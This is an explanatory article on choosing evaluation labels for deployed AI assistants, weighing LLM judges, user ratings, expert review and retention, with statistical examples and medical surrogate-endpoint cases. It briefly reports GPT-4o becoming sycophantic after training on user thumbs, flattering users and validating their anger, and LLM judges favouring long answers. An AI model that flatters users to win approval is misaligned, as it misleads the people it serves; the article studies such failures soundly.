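# Refining evaluation labels toward the true objective: long-run outcomes, expert review and their cost

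## Changing the label while keeping the system

Evaluating an AI system already in use means measuring how well it does its job and deciding what to do about the result. A company with a customer-support chatbot may have thousands of conversations a day and nobody to read them all, so its staff score them in some quicker way and compare one version of the chatbot with another. A *label* is any recorded verdict or outcome used as the standard in such a comparison. It can be a pass from an automatic checker, a customer's thumbs-up, a specialist's opinion of the conversation, or a record that the customer was still a customer two months later. These labels differ greatly in price and speed, and they also conflict, sometimes on which version is better.

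Each version being compared is a *configuration*, meaning a particular language model together with its prompt (the standing instructions it receives before each conversation), the tools it can call, and settings such as how long it may reason before answering. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* similarly treats an evaluation of an agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps, as a test of the model and its surrounding software together.

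Teams can evaluate a system offline, on stored or purpose-written cases that no user sees, or in an *A/B test*, which randomly assigns users to one of two configurations and compares what they do. They use the results to choose which configuration to ship and to set thresholds, such as the score below which a draft reply goes to a human colleague instead of the customer. After a release, they may roll back to the earlier configuration.

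Software can apply a pass mark to each case by itself. In *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026) describe a Netflix system in which one language model writes short explanations of why the service recommends a title and another passes or fails each one. The system sends a failed explanation back for revision up to three times, then drops it if it still fails. People still decide on rollbacks, which are common. Teams at Spotify roll back about 42% of launched experiments to protect a secondary measure, such as session length, crash rate or retention. According to Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals*, no offline evaluation had detected the problems behind those rollbacks.

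### Weights, decision rules and labels

A model's *weights* are the numbers, many billions of them in a large model, that training sets and that determine how it responds to an input. Retraining changes them. A *decision rule* sits outside the model: ship whichever configuration has the higher pass rate, say, or send every reply with a score under 0.7 to a person. A team can rewrite such a rule in an afternoon without touching a weight. The label is what the rule takes as its input, and a team can replace that too, leaving the weights and even the wording of the rule as they were. "Ship the configuration with the higher pass rate" may pick one configuration when an automatic checker awards the passes and the other when specialists do. Refining a label is a change of this last sort: the model stays as it was, and the decision may not. (Swapping one finished model for another counts as a decision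 as well, since it alters neither set of weights.)

Two changes to Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, in spring 2026 provide a fairly clean example. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes both, along with a separate caching bug. On March 4 the company lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because long pauses made the program look frozen. In its internal evaluations, the assistant became much faster and only slightly worse. Users soon complained that it seemed less intelligent, and on April 7 the company reversed the change. On April 16 it added a prompt instruction that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. Engineers then removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop, and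 the company removed the instruction on April 20. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping* (2026) notes that the model weights were unaffected throughout. The company reversed each change after judging it by a different label, which was user reports for the reasoning setting and the broader evaluations for the prompt instruction.

When the labels and the system change together, the resulting change in score is easy to misread. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of whether an AI can reproduce published research results. A researcher then found that the grader was rejecting "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved chance and couldn't be reproduced exactly. After the test was repaired and the model was run with less restrictive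 software around it, it scored 95% with the same weights. Some of the 53-point gain came from better labels and the rest from the better configuration, but the two published scores aren't enough to determine how much each contributed.

The weights, configuration and labels of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT in April 2025, all changed within weeks. OpenAI had retrained the model, in part on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, and the new version flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. Before launch, the offline evaluations looked good and a small A/B test suggested that users liked the model, but some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) recounts that OpenAI went with the users' signals. The company finished the release on a Friday, patched the prompt late on Sunday and began a full rollback on Monday. The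 patch and the rollback were decisions about configurations. The process changes OpenAI then promised largely concerned labels, including a commitment to block launches on the basis of qualitative signals even when A/B results look good. Thumbs had been part of both the training signal and the A/B test, so if the people who click tend to reward agreement, that tendency would have both shaped the model and raised its A/B results.

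### What a label stands in for

The *true objective* is what the people responsible for a system want from it, and they usually cannot observe it directly. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) describes the objective for ChatGPT as whether users leave having done what they came for, which the company says matters more than clicks or time spent. Logs don't record this, so OpenAI also watches whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly, reasoning that they return to something useful. They might also return out of habit, or because the first answer didn't work.

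A *cheap score* is a fast, inexpensive signal that a team can get for every case, such as a click or a grade from an *LLM judge*. An LLM judge is a language model that grades a conversation against written criteria. A *better label* costs more or arrives later, but the team has some reason to think it is closer to the true objective. A label's *fidelity* is how closely the decisions a team makes from it agree with those the true objective would give.

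These terms are relative. A customer's return within seven days is a better label than a click and a cheap score beside six-month retention. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, go as far as using one language model as the better label for another, at 16 times the price, though they expect human raters or business outcomes to fill that role in practice. The failure that concerns them will be familiar to many teams: the judge scores configuration A above B, the team ships A, and users hate it. They put it down to the way LLM judges reward long, elaborate answers whatever their quality. (Where a change raises a stand-in measure and harms the outcome behind it, statisticians speak of the surrogate paradox.)

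### The usual labels for an assistant

A team that runs an assistant will usually work its way down a list like this one.

| Label | Cost | Delay | Likely faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic score (code check or LLM judge) | Often a cent or less per case | Seconds | Rewards length and style; misses whatever its designers did not think to check |
| User rating | Almost nothing | Seconds or minutes | Few people click, and mostly the very pleased or very annoyed; agreeable answers do well |
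| Expert verdict | Dollars or more per case | Hours to weeks | Experts disagree and tire; they see the conversation and seldom its consequences |
| Outcome, such as retention | Little to record, a lot to wait for | Weeks or months | Price, season and habit move it too; gives no reason for a failure |

Automatic scores work best when the task leaves a record that code can check. In Anthropic's example, a booking agent may end by saying it has booked the flight, and code can check whether the reservation exists in the database. For a refund request, code can confirm that the payment went through. An LLM judge has to assess whether the reply explained the resolution clearly. Kong and colleagues list known biases of these judges, including sensitivity to the order and length of the answers and a preference for the judge's own writing.

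User ratings have the advantage of coming from the person the system is supposed to help, but they are rare. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, followed 372 developers at Google through nine weeks with a coding assistant and found thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings on about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. The few who click are also unrepresentative. Suppose 700 of 1,000 customers are content and one in a hundred of them clicks thumbs-up, while one in ten of the other 300 clicks thumbs-down. The company then sees 7 thumbs up and 30 down, an approval rate of 19%, when 70% of customers are content. In simulations by Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback for Large Language Model Quality*, the plain average of user feedback missed the true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points.

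Users also tend to rate an answer early, before they have seen its effects. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with the assistant Claude, found above-baseline thumbs-up rates in exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. In one group of about 50 cases, users sent partners, relatives and former partners messages that the assistant had drafted or coached, and often regretted it immediately. A user who rated such a draft on first reading might well rate it differently the next day.

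The main limit on expert review is volume. At Netflix, trained raters working from guidelines by the company's own writing experts add about 300 rated explanations a week, while the system generates hundreds of thousands. Long-run outcomes are often available for every user from a company's ordinary records, but they take a long time to arrive. For *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) gathered 26 specialists from 15 online platforms and four universities. The specialists agreed that platforms care most about results over quarters or years, while a typical experiment lasts between three days and three months. Long-run outcomes also lack detail. Nam and colleagues note that retention shows a team that a user was dissatisfied, but not why.

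The table runs roughly from quick to slow, but fidelity doesn't necessarily rise with every row. Labels can improve in two separate ways. One is a longer *horizon*, the time between the system's action and the recording of the label, for example a click, then a return within a week, then retention after two months. The other is more careful judgment of the same conversation, from a keyword match to an LLM judge to a trained rater to a specialist with time to check the facts. Even a specialist's careful judgment doesn't show what the customer did afterwards, and retention involves no judgment of the answer. Some teams pursue both. *From Benchmarks to Real-World Impact* (Guo, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) describes a Netflix talk on promotional material such as trailers and synopses. Netflix built experts' criteria (precision, tone, factuality, clarity) into LLM judges, then tested how the scores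 related to short-term engagement and long-term retention.

### An invented example: one assistant, two configurations

In this example, a company randomly assigns customers to one of two configurations of its support assistant, A or B. The company and its figures are invented.

| | A | B | Price of one label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations the LLM judge passes | 80% | 75% | $0.01 |
| Conversations experts would accept | 56% | 65% | $10 |
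| Customers still active after 60 days | 42% | 40% | a 60-day wait |

The rule "ship the configuration with the higher rate" selects A on the judge's scores, B on the experts' verdicts and A again on retention. Expert review adds more careful judgment and retention adds a longer horizon. Both are improvements on the judge in principle, but here they lead to opposite choices. The figures alone don't show why. A may make confident promises that keep customers happy but that an expert knows to be wrong, or customers may stay for reasons that have little to do with support.

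The company would also never see the experts' figures in full, because expert review of 10,000 conversations would cost $100,000, against $100 for the judge. The experts instead read a *random sample*, in which each conversation is equally likely to be chosen. If they read only conversations that ended in a complaint, the acceptance rate would come out too low, and reading more complaints would not help. A second random sample would give a slightly different rate, and the *standard error* measures the typical size of this variation. For a rate *p* from *n* independent cases, it is √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*), so halving it takes four times as many labels.

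If the experts read 400 conversations from each configuration, for $8,000, and accept exactly 56% and 65%, the standard errors are about 2.5 and 2.4 percentage points. The samples are independent, so the standard error of the difference is √(2.5² + 2.4²), or about 3.4 points. A 95% *confidence interval* extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. If the company repeated the review many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true difference. The interval for B's 9-point lead is roughly 2 to 16 points. With 100 conversations each, at a quarter of the price, it would be about −4 to 22, and the company could not rule out that A was better.

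The judge can score 10,000 conversations from each configuration for $200 in total. Experts would accept fewer conversations from A than from the other configuration, yet the judge puts A ahead by 5 points, with a seemingly decisive interval of 3.8 to 6.2. A confidence interval accounts for sampling error but not for a label that measures the wrong thing, so more scores from the same judge would only narrow the interval around the same wrong figure. When Landesberg and Narayan computed 95% intervals from raw judge scores, none of the intervals in 50 repetitions contained the true value. They get usable intervals by calibrating the scores first, which means using a small set of better labels to learn how to convert each judge score into an estimate of the better label.

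Using retention as the label reintroduces sampling error. With 1,000 customers in each group, the interval around A's two-point advantage runs from about −2 to 6 points, so the company could wait the full 60 days and still not know which configuration keeps more customers.

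## What makes one label more faithful than another

A label is faithful for a comparison of two configurations if the one that does better on the label also does better on the true objective. Over many comparisons, the label's fidelity is the share it gets right, perhaps with serious mistakes counted more heavily. If the label is used with a threshold instead, its fidelity depends on whether it puts cases on the correct side. Teams often check a cheap score by labeling a few hundred cases with both that score and a better label, then computing the correlation. This tests the score on individual cases, but the company with the support assistant has to choose between two configurations.

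A label can correlate well with the true objective and still favour the wrong configuration. Treat the experts' verdicts as the true objective for now, and suppose that the judge and the experts both label 100 conversations from each configuration:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes, experts accept | 54 | 63 |
| Judge passes, experts reject | 26 | 12 |
| Judge fails, experts accept | 2 | 2 |
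| Judge fails, experts reject | 18 | 23 |

These counts reproduce the rates in the invented example. The judge and the experts agree on 158 of the 200 conversations, and their verdicts have a correlation of 0.57, yet the judge rates A higher and the experts rate B higher. A second score could equal the expert's verdict (1 for accept, 0 for reject) plus a random error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 2.4. Its correlation with the experts' verdicts would be only about 0.2, but with 10,000 conversations from each configuration, B would have the higher average score about 99 times in 100.

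### Noise, constant bias and uneven bias

The two scores make different kinds of error. For a conversation handled by configuration *c*:

label = true value + *b* + *d*(*c*) + *e*

Here *e* is random noise, which averages zero. The *constant bias* *b* is the same for every configuration, and *d*(*c*) is bias peculiar to configuration *c*. Averaging over many conversations from each configuration and subtracting B from A gives:

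gap in the label = true gap + [*d*(A) − *d*(B)] + average noise

The constant bias has cancelled, and a large enough sample makes the average noise negligible. The difference *d*(A) − *d*(B), called *uneven bias*, stays the same size however many conversations the company scores. It reverses the ranking if it has the opposite sign to the true gap and is larger in magnitude.

In the example, the judge's pass rate is 24 points above the experts' acceptance rate for A and 10 points above it for B, a net bias of 14 points in A's favour. This bias turns a true gap of −9 points into a 5-point lead for A. With only 100 conversations from each configuration, noise would correctly put B ahead in the judge's pass rates about one time in five, but with 10,000 this would almost never happen.

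Constant bias does harm when a decision depends on a level. If the company had promised that experts would accept 70% of conversations, the judge's figures would clear both configurations and the experts' would clear neither. Landesberg and Narayan separate these two uses of a calibrated score, since a claim about which configuration is better needs less than a claim about how good either one is. A judge's taste for long answers becomes an uneven bias when one configuration writes at greater length than the other, so a change of prompt that lengthens replies is risky to evaluate with such a judge. (Whether a noisy label or a slightly biased one is the better buy depends on prices and sample sizes.)

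### Prentice's criterion

Medical statisticians worked on this problem long before language models. A trial that counts deaths may need thousands of patients and several years, so researchers would like to measure something quicker, such as blood pressure or tumour size. They call the quicker measurement a *surrogate endpoint*. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, required more of a surrogate than a close correlation with the true outcome. A test for any effect of the treatments on the surrogate also had to be a valid test for any effect on that outcome.

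To make this checkable he proposed a criterion: once the surrogate is known, the treatment tells nothing more about the outcome. With *Y* for the outcome, *S* for the surrogate and *X* for the treatment, a simple version is:

P(*Y* | *S*, *X*) = P(*Y* | *S*)

For outcomes that occur at some moment, such as death, Prentice wrote it as λ(*t*; *S*(*t*), *x*) = λ(*t*; *S*(*t*)), where λ is the rate at which the outcome occurs at time *t* and *S*(*t*) is the history of the surrogate up to then. He also required the surrogate to carry some information about the outcome, because otherwise a useless measurement could satisfy the equation.

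The judge in the example fails this. Among the conversations it passes, experts accept 54 of 80 from A (67.5%) and 63 of 75 from B (84%), so the configuration is still a useful predictor of whether experts will accept a conversation that passed.

A surrogate in Prentice's sense is specific to a particular set of treatments. He noted that blood pressure might serve for comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but is unlikely to suit a comparison of drugs that lower cholesterol. He also showed that the criterion can be hard to meet with a yes-or-no label, using a diagnosis of "advanced" breast cancer as a surrogate for death in screening trials. The definition of "advanced" must be broad enough that the cancers it excludes carry almost no risk of death, but narrow enough that women who meet it face the same risk whether or not they were screened. Meeting one requirement makes the other harder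 to meet. A pass mark for a chatbot has much the same problem, because a lenient one groups fair answers with excellent ones, and configurations may differ in how many of each they produce.

The criterion is also hard to verify, and it matches Prentice's own definition only for outcomes with two values (Molenberghs, 2002). Three Netflix researchers, Bibaut, Kallus and Lal (2024), explain in *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* that it can fail even when the treatment works entirely through the surrogate. They observe that people with more free time both watch more on a streaming service and keep their subscriptions longer. Suppose a new feature increases everyone's viewing. A subscriber who watches ten hours a week with the feature probably has less free time than one who watches ten hours without it, and so is more likely to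 cancel. The feature therefore still predicts who cancels among subscribers who watch the same amount. An analyst who ignores free time will overestimate how much viewing affects retention, and therefore the feature's long-run benefit.

### When the surrogate improves and the outcome gets worse

In the *surrogate paradox*, a treatment raises a surrogate that is positively correlated with the outcome but harms the outcome itself. The positive correlation makes the paradox hard to spot. Bibaut and colleagues outline how a streaming service could encounter it. The figures below are invented to fit their outline, with 1,000 subscribers assigned to each arm of an A/B test of a new feature.

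| | Subscribers per arm | Weekly hours without / with feature | Still subscribed without / with feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devoted | 600 | 10 / 13 | 95% / 95% |
| Wavering | 400 | 4 / 3 | 50% / 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 7.6 / 9.0 | 77% / 73% |

The feature raises average viewing by 18% but lowers retention by four points. In both arms, subscribers who watch more are more likely to stay, and extra viewing drives no one away. Retention falls because the feature adds hours for subscribers who would have stayed anyway and reduces hours for those whose decision depends on how much they watch. An analyst who fitted a line to data from the arm without the feature would find that retention rises by 7.5 points for each extra hour of viewing, and would predict 87.5% retention with the feature.

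A well-known real case comes from cardiology. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) reports that people who have irregular extra heartbeats after a heart attack have almost four times the usual risk of dying from cardiac complications. The drugs encainide, flecainide and moricizine suppressed the extra beats. The US Food and Drug Administration approved them for patients with severe arrhythmias, and more than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took them, although nobody had tested whether they prevented deaths.

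The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial did test it. Its *Preliminary report* (1989) describes how the investigators first gave heart-attack survivors one of the drugs and recorded their heart rhythm. Arrhythmia was suppressed in 1,727 of the 2,309 patients recruited, and only these patients were randomly assigned to active drug or placebo. After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 taking the matching placebo (3.0%). The relative risk was 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), and the investigators stopped that part of the trial. Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the two drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

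Because of this design, every patient in the comparison had already improved on the surrogate, so nobody could blame the deaths on a failure to suppress the arrhythmia. In *Events in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), 8.5% of the 318 patients who survived the first phase but did not enter the randomised comparison died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 4% of those on placebo. Patients who qualified for the comparison did better than the others even without a drug, so a doctor who compared the two groups might have concluded that suppression protects people.

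Fleming and DeMets write that "a correlate does not a surrogate make," and they describe four ways a surrogate can fail. The surrogate may be a by-product of the disease that plays no part in causing the outcome. The disease may cause harm through several paths, and the treatment may affect only the one that runs through the surrogate. The treatment may work through a path that the surrogate doesn't reflect. Or the treatment may have effects unrelated to the disease. They consider this last explanation the most likely in most cases, but concede that they can only speculate about any particular case.

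Sodium fluoride plausibly had such a side effect. In a four-year trial with 202 women who had osteoporosis, it raised bone density in the lower spine by 35%, but the treated women had 72 fractures outside the spine, compared with 24 in the placebo group. The new bone was denser but more brittle. Laboratory measures can also miss a real benefit. Interferon-γ cut serious infections by 70% in children with a rare immune disorder but left the laboratory measures unchanged, so a shorter trial based on those measures would have led researchers to reject it. For HIV drugs, researchers relied on the count of CD4 immune cells. It improved significantly in seven of the eight trials where treatment slowed progression to AIDS or death, but also in six of the eight where treatment did not. A favourable CD4 result was therefore right in only 7 of 13 trials.

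### The Bing bug

Microsoft had a similar problem when a bug in an experiment caused its search engine, Bing, to show some users very poor results. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. Both figures fed directly into the goals executives had set for Bing's share of all search queries and its revenue per search. By those measures the bug was an improvement, because people who couldn't find what they wanted searched again and the advertisements looked more relevant beside bad results.

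The researchers responded by breaking the query count into parts:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. Experimenters fix the number of users in each arm of an A/B test, so that number can't be used to tell which version is better. Queries per session is ambiguous because it can rise when people are struggling and fall either when they find the answer sooner or when they give up. Kohavi and colleagues would reduce it only if users complete their task. They proposed sessions per user as the key measure to increase, reasoning that satisfied people come back more often, and they would accept higher revenue only if it did not hurt such measures of engagement.

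To see what the total can hide, imagine a user who goes from 10 sessions of 2 queries each to 8 sessions of 2.75. Queries rise from 20 to 22, the same 10% as in the Bing case, while the user comes back less often. Sessions per user is still a surrogate, though, and the researchers assume rather than show that a better experience eventually brings more users. (Some effects on platforms also change sign as the weeks pass, so the date of measurement matters as well as the measure.)

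### Reliable labels for the wrong thing

A query counter is extremely reliable, meaning two people counting the same log will get the same number. Reliability is separate from *construct validity*, the degree to which a measurement captures the concept its users care about. Repeating a measurement, or adding raters who follow the same instructions, can improve reliability without improving validity.

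Health care offers an example with unusually complete data. US hospitals and insurers use commercial algorithms to choose patients for programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to people with complex needs. By industry estimates, such tools are applied to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm's developers wanted to find patients with great health needs, but they used the next year's medical spending as the training label.

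The algorithm predicted spending well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients generated $1,801 less in spending per year than White patients with the same number of conditions, probably in part because they had poorer access to care and trusted it less. Spending therefore had the uneven bias described above, but between patients instead of between configurations. The researchers then simulated selection without that bias by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. In the simulation, the Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

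Spending was a reasonable choice of label, since the programmes aim partly to save money, insurers already hold the data, and sicker people cost more on average. Obermeyer and colleagues tested how much the choice mattered by training three new models in the same way on different labels. The models performed similarly by the usual measures of prediction, so a team comparing them on accuracy alone would have seen little reason to worry about the label. Yet the Black share of the highest-risk group was 14.1% when the label was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

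One of their simulations kept the original algorithm's scores but chose, among patients with similar scores, those with the most predicted chronic conditions. Black patients would have made up 26.9% of those enrolled, compared with 19.2% when doctors decided who joined the programme. The manufacturer confirmed the bias on data from more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, and worked with the researchers on a label that combined cost with health. Retraining the algorithm on that label reduced the bias by 84%, the news site HealthExec reports.

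### Testing a label before it replaces another

The most direct test uses past experiments in which the team eventually learned the outcome it cared about. For each one, the team computes the effect on the old label, the proposed label and the outcome, then counts how often each label would have led to the right decision. Medical statisticians call this trial-level surrogacy, and the 16 HIV trials are an example of a measure that failed the test. The test needs many experiments. Fleming and DeMets wanted a surrogate in a definitive trial to be wrong no more than 2.5% to 10% of the time, and a dozen past launches can't establish a rate that low. A dozen launches can still expose a proposed label that does no better than the old one.

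A team with few past experiments can test the label on a change that everyone agrees is bad. Kohavi and colleagues warn against any measure that a team can easily improve by doing something clearly wrong for the business, and queries per user is one such measure. Old bugs are useful for this test because the team can use the existing logs without harming more users. For a support assistant, the team could also write a configuration that gives evasive or padded answers to stored questions and check that it scores lower on the label.

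Prentice's criterion gives a third test wherever some cases have both the proposed label and a more trusted one. The team compares cases with the same proposed label and checks whether the trusted label still differs between configurations. The company in the example can run this test on its 800 expert reviews. If they follow the proportions in the first table, experts accept 67.5% of the 320 judge-passed conversations from A and 84% of the 300 from B. The difference is 16.5 points, with a 95% interval of about 10 to 23, so the judge clearly fails. The mean-residual test that Landesberg and Narayan use is less demanding, since it requires only that a calibrated score's errors average zero in each configuration. The same comparison should also cover groups of users, since the health-cost label looked sound until someone compared patients with equal scores by race.

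Data will not settle every question about a label, particularly a new one with no track record. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three questions from the statistician Tyler VanderWeele for judging the risk of a surrogate paradox. Might the treatment harm the outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate? Might something else explain why the surrogate and outcome are correlated, as free time does for viewing and retention? Might the treatment change the surrogate in one group of people while the surrogate affects the outcome in another, as with the devoted and wavering subscribers? Answering "probably not" to all three justifies more confidence, but these answers are still opinions, and cardiologists might well have given them about arrhythmia in 1986.

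Passing these tests validates a label only for the kinds of change the team tried it on, so a new kind of change needs new tests. A judge that ranks prompt edits correctly may still misrank two language models, just as blood pressure may predict patient outcomes for one class of drug and mislead for another.

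## Long-run outcomes such as retention

Measuring a long-run outcome takes weeks or months. The wait is worthwhile only if it changes decisions, which happens when a configuration's effect in the second week is a poor guide to its effect in the sixth month. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments*, describe two common ways an effect can change over time. Under a *novelty effect*, users respond strongly to an unfamiliar feature and then lose interest. Under a *primacy effect*, the benefit grows as users learn what the feature can do. An assistant that takes practice to use well could plausibly show either.

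### How effects change over months

Most of the platform specialists convened by Sigerson and colleagues thought that effects often change in size over time but rarely change sign. In a Pinterest test, badges raised daily active users by 7% at first and by 2.5% later, so an early decision to keep them would still have been right. Microsoft researchers reported in 2012 that they could not find any experiment whose result was significant in one direction and later became significant in the other.

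The specialists suspect that published work overstates reversals, because a reversal makes a better story. There is also a bias in the opposite direction, because platforms tend to stop experiments that look bad early, so a change that starts badly and ends well seldom runs long enough for anyone to see the improvement. Sigerson and colleagues concede that systematic public evidence is scarce, and "rare" is best read as the experience of people who mostly watched promising changes.

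They name three kinds of change for which reversals are more likely: changes to the quality or relevance of content, aggressive charging in games, and some pricing tests. The first kind most resembles a change in an assistant's answers. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects two of the cases below, and Sigerson and colleagues add the one about notifications.

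| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube ranks "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher than in the comparison group after three months |
| Facebook sends only the more relevant notifications | Time spent falls | Time spent higher than in the control group after a year |
| Facebook drops some quality terms from its ranking for a random group | Impressions up about 0.4% after one month | Overall activity lower after two years |

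In each case the version with poorer content did better at first. An experiment at Bing suggests why. When engineers deliberately made search results less relevant, users first put more effort into rewording their queries, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often. The table's sources are thin, though. The YouTube figures come from an executive quoted in a 2017 book, and the Facebook ranking figures come from an internal document and another book, without confidence intervals. When the reversals appeared also matters for choosing a horizon, because a team that checked after 60 days might have caught the one at YouTube but could easily have missed the one in Facebook's ranking.

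Pandora, an internet radio service, has published a much fuller record of an effect that kept its sign and grew. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company randomly assigned almost 35 million listeners to different amounts of advertising and kept each assignment for 21 months, from June 2014 to April 2016. The plan gave nine groups three, four or six breaks an hour, with an average of 1, 1.5 or 2 advertisements per break. The groups differed less than planned, partly because Pandora did not always have a suitable advertisement to play. The group with the fewest advertisements heard 2.7 an hour, and the group with the most heard 5.0.

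The gap in listening between these groups grew slowly and levelled off only after 12 to 15 months. By the final month, the group with the lightest advertising was listening 1.8% more than the control group, and the group with the heaviest was listening 2.9% less. A 1% increase in advertising reduced listening by about 0.02% in the first month and 0.07% by the end, so a test lasting a month or two could have understated the effect by a factor of three.

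Whether such an error changes a decision depends on the company's goal. Suppose the company plays 10% more advertisements an hour. The early estimate implies that listening falls by 0.2% and the total number of advertisements heard rises by 9.8%. The later estimate implies that listening falls by 0.7% and the total rises by 9.2%. If the company considered only the number of advertisements heard, the short test would have supported the same choice. The difference would matter much more to a company that mainly wanted a larger audience.

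The time needed to measure a long-run effect also differs between outcomes of the same change. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* describes a later Pandora experiment with more than seven million users, in which listening took more than a year to stabilise and subscription purchases took less than six months.

Specialists at the workshop estimated that the effect of a social media ranking change on daily active users has a "half-life" of about a month, the time it takes to reach half its final size. If the effect follows a simple exponential curve, it will have reached 28% of its final size on day 14 and 75% on day 60. The sample needed to detect an effect grows with the inverse square of its size, so a team measuring on day 14 would need about 13 times as many users as a team measuring after the effect had settled.

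### What retention measures, and how many users it takes

For the company with the support assistant, retention can mean that a customer is still paying, has used the product in the past month, or has opened the chat again. Opening the chat again is a doubtful sign of success, since people whose problem is solved have no reason to go back to support. The invented example measured retention as the share of customers still active after 60 days, which was 42% for A and 40% for B.

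A test's *power* is the chance that it will detect a difference of a given size. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the number of customers needed in each group is roughly:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*(A)(1 − *p*(A)) + *p*(B)(1 − *p*(B))] / [*p*(A) − *p*(B)]²

With 42% and 40%, this gives 7.85 × 0.4836 / 0.0004, or about 9,500 customers per group. Detecting a one-point difference would take about 38,000 per group. With the 1,000 per group in the earlier example, power is only about 15%. A significant result would also overstate the difference, because the observed gap must exceed 4.3 points to be significant in a test of that size, and the true gap is 2.

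The two groups together need 19,000 customers. If 300 eligible customers a day contact support for the first time, enrolling them all takes nine weeks, and the last one has a label 60 days later. A single comparison therefore takes four months, and the supplier may well have replaced the model by then.

A yes-or-no retention label treats someone who came back once the same as someone who came back every day. Counting active days records that difference and can make a change easier to detect. In the final month of Pandora's experiment, each additional advertisement per hour reduced the share of people who listened at all by 0.92%, the number of days on which they listened by 1.91%, and total hours by 2.08%. Total hours fell most but also varied most from person to person. Dividing each effect by its standard error gives about 21 for listening at all, 29 for active days and 18 for hours. Pandora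 would therefore have needed about twice as many listeners to detect the change in simple retention as reliably as the change in active days.

### Departures that have not happened yet

When the company checks its figures, many active customers won't have reached day 60. Statisticians call their outcomes *censored* because the company knows that these customers have stayed so far but not whether they will stay until day 60. Suppose A has 1,000 customers. Of the 600 who started at least 60 days ago, 180 left in their first 30 days and 168 in the next 30, so 252 stayed until day 60. The other 400 started 30 days ago, and 280 of them are still active.

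If the company counts everyone who is still active, it gets 532 out of 1,000, or 53%. This is too high, because the newer customers have had less time to leave. If it discards the newer customers, it gets the correct 42% but wastes 400 records. The usual solution, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, multiplies the survival rates of successive periods. Of all 1,000 customers, 70% survived the first 30 days. Of the 420 who entered the second 30 days, 60% survived them. The estimate is 0.70 × 0.60, or 42%, and every record has contributed to it. (The method does assume that newer customers will leave at the same rate as older ones.)

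The mistake has little effect on the ranking when A and B enrol customers at the same pace, since it inflates both figures alike. But teams often release a new configuration to a few users before expanding. The new configuration then has more recent customers, so a plain count of who is still active favours it. Renewal dates can also distort the count, because a subscriber with a 30-day plan who gives up on the service in the first week still counts as retained until the plan runs out.

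Short tests also miss many infrequent users. Sigerson and colleagues point out that an experiment enrols people who use the service while it runs, so it over-represents heavy users. Someone who visits every two months may never enter a two-week test, but such people may account for much of the retention a company could still gain.

### Staying is not always a benefit

People may stay with a service because it is useful, out of habit, or because they have an annual contract or years of stored documents there, and retention doesn't distinguish between these reasons. Goli and colleagues describe music streaming as a habit-forming good, for which past listening changes how much a person gets out of more listening. An assistant could raise retention by teaching its users something or by leaving them less able to manage without it, and the company couldn't tell which from the retention rate alone.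 Kohavi and colleagues recommend testing a metric by checking whether an obviously bad change would improve it. Retention fails this test, since a company can raise it by hiding the cancel button.

A natural check is to ask users directly, and several platforms ask a random sample whether a particular post was worth their time. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues held were already using such answers in ranking. Because the platform chooses whom to ask, these surveys avoid much of the selection that distorts clicks and thumbs ratings, but they cover only single items. Questions about a person's overall satisfaction or well-being address the worry about dependence more directly, though changes in ranking seldom shift the answers enough for a typical experiment to measure.

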